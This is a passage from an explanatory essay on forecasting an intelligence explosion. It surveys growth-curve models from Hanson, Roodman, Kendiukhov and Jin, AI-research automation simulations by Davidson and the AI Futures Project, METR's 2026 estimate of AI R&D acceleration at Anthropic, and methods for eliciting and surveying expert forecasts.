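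They thought singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", so they did not expect anything to become infinite. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that this transition had begun. Interpreting the singularity this way makes the forecast more plausible but much harder to test, since either an explosion or a slowdown near the predicted date could count as the change of regime.

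In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern, in which two million years of world output form a sequence of modes, each with its own steady exponential growth. The last row of the table assumes that the next transition speeds up growth as much as one of the previous two did.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
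| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A possible next mode | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, this is because the economy is still moving from farming to industry. It took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Applying the same speed-ups to that figure gives a doubling time of 28 to 48 days. Even at 48 days, output would grow about 190-fold in a year, far above the 30% annual growth that Davidson calls explosive.

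Two transitions are a very small sample from which to predict a third. But if the pattern continued, it would lead to a finite-time singularity even though each mode is only exponential. Suppose every mode lasts eight doublings and is 144 times as fast as the one before. After the mode with a doubling time of 16 days ends, all later modes together would take about one more day.

Recent decades of steady growth are evidence against a continuously accelerating curve, but not against Hanson's modes, in which growth is steady until the next transition.

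### Roodman's random histories

A fitted curve treats history as one correct path with errors around it. If the Black Death puts the population below the curve, the curve and its final date stay where they are. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead built a model in which a shock affects everything that comes after it. The model describes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If Y is this output, then in each tiny interval of time dt it changes by

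dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

- **sY^(1+B)** is growth from reinvested output. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and 1 + B corresponds to φ.
- **δY** is a steady percentage gain or loss, such as depreciation.
- **The last term** adds the randomness. At every moment dW is a new random shock, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Because of the equation's last term, every run produces a different history from the same starting point. In one of Roodman's runs the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

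Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They begin with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end at $74 trillion. The early figures are rough, so Roodman gave them less weight. He quotes the historians behind many of the population estimates, who jokingly admitted that they had sometimes pulled numbers out of the sky.

The best fit for B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In the fitted model, starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the 95% range for that median is 16 years either way.

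| Data | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative series by Brad De Long, ending in 2000 | 2022 |

Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% probability that by 2043 growth will reach the more practical threshold of 30% in a year.

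The simulations behind these probabilities include the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the four fitted numbers, but not the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Someone who gives the equation a 10% chance of describing this century, and otherwise expects growth to stay near 3%, should give an explosion by 2100 a probability of about 10%, and the 1 in 10^69 figure barely changes that estimate.

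### How recent growth counts against the model

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date, simulating output up to that date, and checking where the actual figure fell among the results. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no pattern over time. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

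Ignoring depreciation and randomness, the time left before output becomes infinite is roughly 1/(B × the growth rate). For that time to be 28 years as of 2019, the economy would have needed to be growing by about 6.5% a year. It actually grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, which would put the explosion around 2069.

The predicted date also moves later as new data arrive. The median explosion was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and still 28 years away with data up to 2019.

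Roodman still thinks dismissing the result would be a mistake, because economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four double, output quadruples, because twice the labour, capital and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold, to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at rates that output doesn't affect.

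One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that the explosion is unsurprising, because it follows by simple mathematics from the assumption that the effort put into innovation grows with the population. It therefore matters whether that assumption still holds. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas. Over the last century, richer societies have had fewer children, which weakens this feedback loop. AI could restore it, since a richer world could build more artificial researchers, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. But the historical data can't show whether AI will be able to do this.

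### When volatility prevents a singularity

Kendiukhov applied randomness to AI itself. In his model, people improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it is as intelligent as they are. AI then takes over its own improvement, and its level A follows the equation A′ = kA², so φ is 2. As an illustration, he assumed that AI doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence was 100 times the level of AI in 2019. AI then matches human intelligence after ten years, and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later, in about 2031. He regarded this date as a lower bound.

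He then added random shocks that grow as fast as the feedback does:

dA = kA²dt + σA²dW

In one set of simulations, the equation without shocks reached infinity after 25 periods. With shocks, some runs exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and others did not explode within the 200 periods simulated. In another set, with k at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, the singularity was due after 100 periods but did not occur within any reasonable time.

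The reason is easier to see from 1/A, which reaches zero when A reaches infinity. The feedback lowers 1/A at the constant rate k, but shocks raise it on average. For example, if A is 10 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 5, 1/A becomes either 1/15 or 1/5, which average 0.13, up from 0.10. In Kendiukhov's equation, shocks raise 1/A at an average rate of σ²A, which exceeds k once A exceeds k/σ². With k at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, that threshold is A = 1, where the simulation starts.

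Shocks can prevent a singularity in Kendiukhov's model because he assumes that they grow in percentage terms as AI improves. A typical shock at an AI level of 10 is ten times as large, in percentage terms, as one at a level of 1. In Roodman's equation, shocks grow more slowly than the feedback, and an explosion stays almost certain. Roodman chose his form partly because it makes the equation solvable, and Kendiukhov simply assumed his. So whether randomness prevents a singularity depends on how volatility changes at levels of technology that nobody has observed.

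### Successive S-curves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reached the opposite conclusion from Roodman by fitting a different kind of curve. They assumed that AI develops in waves, each of which follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and added the waves together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave, a is the total it will eventually add, m is the year of fastest progress, and w sets how long the wave lasts. Jin and colleagues mainly used the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and their fit gave three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The first two waves account for 15 and 63 systems, and the third for about 1,665. They expect the third wave to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a fourth, and they conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable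 future.

The fitted curve peaks at about 96 new systems a year in mid-2024, falls only to about 89 by December 2026, and doesn't drop to half its peak until 2032. A count of new systems in 2026 could therefore do little to confirm or refute the forecast slowdown.

The claim that the field is past its fastest point is hard to reconcile with measures of capability so far, where Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four. Jin and colleagues could answer that reasoning models were the breakthrough that started a new wave, but they don't define a breakthrough or say how likely one is. The number of well-known systems is also a poor measure of how close a singularity is, because an intelligence explosion could begin with a single system, in a year when companies released fewer systems than before.

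### Opposite futures from the same past

All these forecasts share a weakness, which an invented example illustrates. The table below compares a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 60 with a constant plus one logistic wave, which levels off at 762.

| Year | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 116 |
| 20 | 150 | 147 |
| 30 | 200 | 205 |
| 40 | 300 | 300 |
| 50 | 600 | 424 |
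| 60 | Infinite | 548 |

The curves differ by at most 4% over the first 40 years, which is less than the typical error in the 1960 population fit. A researcher in year 40 with data of that quality could not tell them apart.

The same problem arises with real data. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports that the 1960 formula also fits population reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Kendiukhov found that high volatility can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so even a long exponential trend in AI wouldn't rule out a later explosion. When Roodman added natural resources to a deterministic version of his model, output again rose explosively, but then collapsed as the economy used up the resources.

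Jin and colleagues compared their S-curves with a log-periodic power law, the kind of curve Johansen and Sornette used, whose waves shorten as it approaches a critical date. They scored each fit with the Akaike information criterion, in which a closer fit lowers the score and extra parameters raise it, so lower scores are better. For the total number of AI systems, the S-curves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88. The difference of 0.33 favours the S-curves by a ratio of only e^(0.33/2), or 1.18 to 1. Someone who initially considered the two curves equally likely would now give the S-curves a probability of 54%.

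The S-curves scored about 5 points better on the count for industry and about 70 points better on the count for academia. But these scores probably overstate the evidence. The data are running totals, so errors in neighbouring years are not independent, and almost any flexible rising curve will follow such data closely.

Information about causes can distinguish the curves sooner than a longer series of totals can. World fertility fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. While the population was still ahead of the doomsday curve, demographers already knew from evidence of this decline that growth would slow.

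## Simulating the automation of AI research

Forethought's simulation begins when AI does all AI research. Other models begin with today's AI, so they also cover the years when people and AI share the work. For each year, they calculate how much companies spend on chips, how fast algorithms improve, how much of the research AI can do, and how much that speeds up research the following year. These models estimate both when AI research will be fully automated and how fast AI will progress afterward.

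### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model of 2023 set the pattern. It assumes that what an AI can do depends on the effective compute that went into training it, and it repeats four steps:

1. Companies spend money on chips and research.
2. More chips, better chips and better algorithms raise the effective compute of the largest training run.
3. The resulting AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including research on chips and algorithms.
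4. World output rises and research speeds up, which leaves more money and better technology for the next round.

The most important input is the effective compute needed for an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 arithmetic operations using 2022 algorithms. If algorithms became 100,000 times as efficient, 10^31 operations would be enough. Other inputs are how much less computing power an AI needs to do only 20% of tasks, how fast spending grows, how quickly research gets harder, and how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others.

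The last of these inputs determines how much partial automation helps. Suppose a project requires ten equally long tasks. If AI does five of them instantly, the project takes half as long, and if it does nine, a tenth as long. In general, automating a share f of the tasks speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

In an invented example of this loop, fully automating AI research requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, or four powers of ten. Each year, chips add half a power of ten, and algorithm research at its normal pace adds another half. Each power of ten lets AI do another 25% of the research tasks. Algorithm research speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour, because it also needs computing power for experiments.

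| Year | Powers of ten to go | Tasks AI can do | Speed-up of algorithm research | Progress that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 25% | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 52% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 82% | 2.4 | Finished after 5 months |

Without help from AI, the same progress would take four years. Partial automation saves seven months, or eleven if the model recalculates continuously instead of once a year.

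Davidson ran his model many times with inputs drawn from his own distributions. The economy reached full automation before 2100 in 89% of the runs, and the probability of a slow takeoff was 74%.

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wake-up", when investors see AI's potential and spend much more | 2026 | 2036 | 2083 |
| AI can do 20% of research and development | 2026 | 2036 | 2082 |
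| AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks | 2027 | 2038 | 2088 |
| AI can do all of the economy's tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Time from 20% to 100% of the economy | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Time for world growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 12.2 years |

The median dates for 20% and 100% of the economy are five years apart, but the median gap between them is 2.9 years. The two figures can differ because the run with the median date for one event is generally not the run with the median date for the other.

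"Slow takeoff" usually means, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. The 89% is the probability of full automation only, and the model has no variable for a political decision to stop.

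Some of the model's inputs now look too slow. In the median run, investors wake up to AI's potential in 2036. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year in the range of $10 billion, and that its coding tool alone passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. METR estimates that by October 2026 AI was causing most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, a decade before the median run automates even 20% of research. These events don't refute the model, since about one run in ten is this early. They suggest that 10^36 was too high or that algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, but the dates alone can't show which.

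The assumption that training compute determines ability has also become harder to defend, because reasoning models gain much of their ability by working longer on each answer.

### The models behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project first modelled the path to superintelligence for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later.

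Two models accompanied the story. The timelines model estimated when AI would code better than the best human engineers, partly by extending METR's trend in time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes with a given success rate. The takeoff model covered the steps from there to superintelligence. For each step, its authors estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and divided that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. A step that would take people ten years takes one year if AI makes research ten times as fast.

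The story's date, 2027, was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, not an output of these models. His median was later by the time of publication, but Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The takeoff model influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the team used the models mainly to explain its reasoning.

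When AI 2027 came out, its authors still considered 2027 the single most likely year. A forecaster could give 2027 a probability of 15%, give every other year less, and still have a median of 2030. Readers who took the year in the title for the median would have overestimated the authors' confidence in an early date.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation of the leading AI company. In this model, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, while "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by their worth, and it improves the software with diminishing returns. Better software and more training compute then raise all of the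 AI's skills for the next step of the simulation.

The simulation goes through three stages.

**Automating coding.** The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an AI needs to take over the coding. In the original version, the authors set this amount by choosing the time horizon such an AI would have, then estimating how quickly time horizons grow with effective compute.

**Automating research taste.** AI may be able to write all the code and still choose worse experiments than the best human researchers. The model rates AI's taste against the range among human researchers. It uses estimates of where AI stands in that range when coding is fully automated, and how far each further increase in effective compute moves it up. Taste has no record comparable to METR's time horizons, so this stage depends more on judgement.

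**The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research. Progress keeps accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, which is the same condition as the threshold for r. In some runs, superintelligence follows within months. In others, the acceleration dies out and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

The milestones have exact definitions, two of which take the form of a choice that a company would have to make.

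| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI matches or outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task |
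| Artificial superintelligence | The AI beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice their margin over the median professional |

A company can pass the test for an Automated Coder while its engineers are still useful. Suppose its engineers would produce 50 units of software a month without AI, AI alone would produce 80, and both together produce 120. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by a third.

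The model's first forecasts put full coding automation about three years later than the AI 2027 models had, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

By April the authors had moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. METR had published a new version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and new systems had continued that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was so impressed by the AI system Opus 4.6 that he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

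Both changes matter. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from a one-hour horizon to a three-year horizon takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Going from one hour to one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at 4 months per doubling. The full model's forecast moved by less than this 25-month difference because its horizons don't grow at a steady rate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also knew that the required horizon was close to a guess. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite horizon, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. In August they therefore added two other ways of setting the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by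 which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his numbers at a time.

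| Inputs | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |

The present uplift causes the widest spread and is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, but they may overrate their own tools. In an experiment with software developers, METR (2026) measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers these figures too low because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. It also found its time measurements unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once.

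All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs and each method supplied only one number, the effective compute required for the Automated Coder. If another part of the model were wrong, such as the effect of partial automation on the pace of research, the three methods would still agree.

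The August version also made very fast takeoffs less likely. Better software now helps only after the company has trained a new system with it, a delay like the generation time in Ord's analysis.

| Median for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

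The authors reached these overall judgements by starting from the model and adjusting for what they think it leaves out. The ranges around the medians are wide. In August, Lifland put the 10th percentile at June 2027 and the 90th at October 2070.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

A measurement from inside an AI company became available in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

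The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the main estimate was about 1.7 before recent unreleased models were added.

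METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR complains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their systems.

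The index data alone allow a less dramatic reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. The jump coincides with Mythos, a larger family of models. Such a jump adds to the measured acceleration but need not happen again, so if this reading is right, a forecast for 2027 should use the lower rate.

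A doubled pace for one year is still well short of the six years of progress in two that METR asked forecasters about in 2025. But a small change in overall progress can require a large change in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

- **From overall progress to software.** Progress comes from both training compute and software. If each used to contribute half and the compute half hasn't changed, software has to supply three times as much as before to double the total. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to supply 2.5 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
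- **From software to labour.** If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
- **From the first months to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the pace therefore takes ever more labour, and Cotra puts the present need at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, which fits. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

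Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI labour caused so much of the acceleration. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out. In Cotra's second step, tripling software progress requires the product of labour and experiment compute to rise ninefold. If experiment compute had risen to four times its old trend, a 2.25-fold labour uplift would be enough.

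### How one estimate moved the forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's figures into a single input, a rate of AI progress 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. This is close to 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In the August model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026 had a probability below 4% even under Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

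Among the simulated histories that matched the 1.7, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well moved the dates later, because the remaining runs accelerated less steeply. The paper compares these results with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
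| Research taste improves at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point of the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, and some depend on its employees' reports of their own productivity, so an error in that information would affect several rows.

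The authors' overall judgements were less extreme than the filtered model's results. They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% probability that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They named METR's report as the biggest single source of the change, though other evidence contributed.

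Filtering on a speed-up of 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as an observation. Suppose 4% of a model's runs have a speed-up of 1.7 and the other 96% have one of 1.2. If the evidence is five times as likely in the fast runs as in the slow ones, the fast runs should get a probability of 17%, but the filter gives them 100%. If the evidence is 50 times as likely, they should get 68%. The strength of the evidence depends largely on what Anthropic redacted.

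There is also a reason to revise the estimate by more than this calculation suggests. The model gave a probability of less than 4% to what seems to have happened, so it may have been wrong about partial automation from the start. If it was, its 96% figure deserves little trust. The authors looked for the mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion.

Small differences in the estimated speed-up produce large differences in the forecast date. Suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. If the speed-up was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, it reaches 10 in November 2027. If it was only 1.4 in November, it reaches 10 in February 2029. METR's doubling implies a speed-up of 1.4 if AI caused half of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point about extrapolating an exponential from noisy observations. Mowshowitz agrees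 that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Future updates may not have better measurements to draw on. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum to show further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

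### From automated research to superintelligence

METR measured progress at AI research, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI must match top experts in virtually every field. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt the next step, to expertise in other fields, because an AI may need data from medicine, law or business that it can't produce by improving software. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone on the same path, and METR's report contains no evidence about it.

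The probability that both steps happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance that the second then follows. If a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI then has an 80% chance of following before 2028, the overall probability is 48%. If the second chance is only 30%, the overall probability is 18%, however good the evidence for the first step is.

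The 2026 forecasts also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and this condition may not hold. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Lifland and his co-authors used their November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. If companies did pause, nobody could check the forecasts.

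## Turning expert judgement into probability distributions

Many inputs to these simulations are opinions. Nobody has measured how much AI would speed up research after full automation, so Forethought's range of 2 to 32 times rests largely on a few people's guesses. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such guesses from experts in a form a model can use.

### From a question to a curve

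Suppose a modeller wants an AI researcher's opinion of that speed-up. "How much would AI speed up AI research?" is too vague, because it could refer to software or to all progress, and to the first month or the first decade. A common test is whether someone who knew the whole future could answer the question without asking what it means. A better question is, "In the first year that AI does all the research at a leading company, what will be the ratio of the company's doublings in software efficiency to its doublings the year before?"

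The modeller then asks for percentiles, starting with the 90th. The researcher answers 40, meaning she thinks there is a 10% chance that the speed-up will be greater than that. Her median is 8, so she would be equally happy to bet on a higher or a lower result.

Two percentiles are enough to determine a log-normal distribution. In a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The log-normal is a bell curve in the logarithm, so its standard deviation is

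σ = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.28 = ln(40 ÷ 8) ÷ 1.28 = 1.26

The modeller shows her what her two answers imply. The fitted curve gives a 5% chance that the speed-up is below 1, meaning that full automation would slow research down. She considers this impossible, because the company would put its human researchers back to work. The modeller therefore fits the log-normal only to the part of the speed-up above 1. She also sees a 2.4% chance of a speed-up above 100, remembers that experiments would still take computing time, and lowers her 90th percentile to 30.

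| | First fit | Nothing below 1 | Lower 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her median | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Her 90th percentile | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Implied 10th percentile | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Chance of a speed-up below 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a speed-up above 100 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

She never gave an opinion about speed-ups above 100. The 0.8% comes from the shape of the curve, and the most extreme outcomes of a simulation can depend on it. A third percentile helps check the shape. If she puts the 10th percentile at 5 instead of 2.7, no curve of this type fits all three answers, and the modeller has to try another type or ask which answer she trusts least.

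The choice of curve can also make some opinions impossible to represent. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a gamma distribution, another curve with a long upper tail, to three answers from each researcher about when human-level AI would arrive. The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that there is a 40% chance such AI never arrives. The fitted curve treats that possibility as a very late arrival instead.

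### Overconfidence and anchoring

People usually make their ranges too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained quantities such as American egg production. More than 40% of the true values fell outside those ranges. After the students had seen their results, about one in five true values still fell outside their new ranges.

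Mistakes of this size greatly change the tail probabilities. If the researcher's 90th percentile of 30 is really her 75th, the chance of a speed-up above 100 is about 10% instead of 0.8%.

Practice with feedback is one remedy for overconfidence. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people give wider and more accurate ranges when asked for the low and high ends in separate questions, apparently because they then think about each end on its own. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues got less overconfident ranges by asking experts for a low figure, a high figure and a best guess, and then asking how sure they were that the truth lay between the low and high figures. These experiments used questions with known answers, so it is uncertain how much the remedies help with an event that has never happened.

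Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues reduced it by asking people why the anchor might be wrong. Collecting an expert's own figure before showing anyone else's also seems sensible. The Uncertain Future probably anchored its users by listing expert views beside its questions.

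Estimates of small probabilities may depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of human extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good defence of the 5% figure, but answers of 1% could still come from people who meant something much smaller.

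### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Surveys have mostly asked when human-level AI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also asked what would happen next. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents assumed that such a machine existed, then gave the probability that, within two years and within 30 years, there would be one that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

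| Group | Replies | Response rate | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
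| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The overall 75% depends heavily on who replied. People who had chosen to attend conferences on general intelligence supplied 42% of the answers. If each group's median counted equally, the average would be 64%. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts expect superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, but the most cited authors gave this a median probability of 50%.

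Thirty years is also long enough for superintelligence to arrive without any acceleration in progress. The two-year question is a closer test of an intelligence explosion, and no group's median answer was above 15%.

When asked for the date by which human-level AI would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents chose "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated the median of 2075. If "never" counts as later than every date, the median of all 170 answers is at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which is probably later than 2075.

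### Three questions about an explosion

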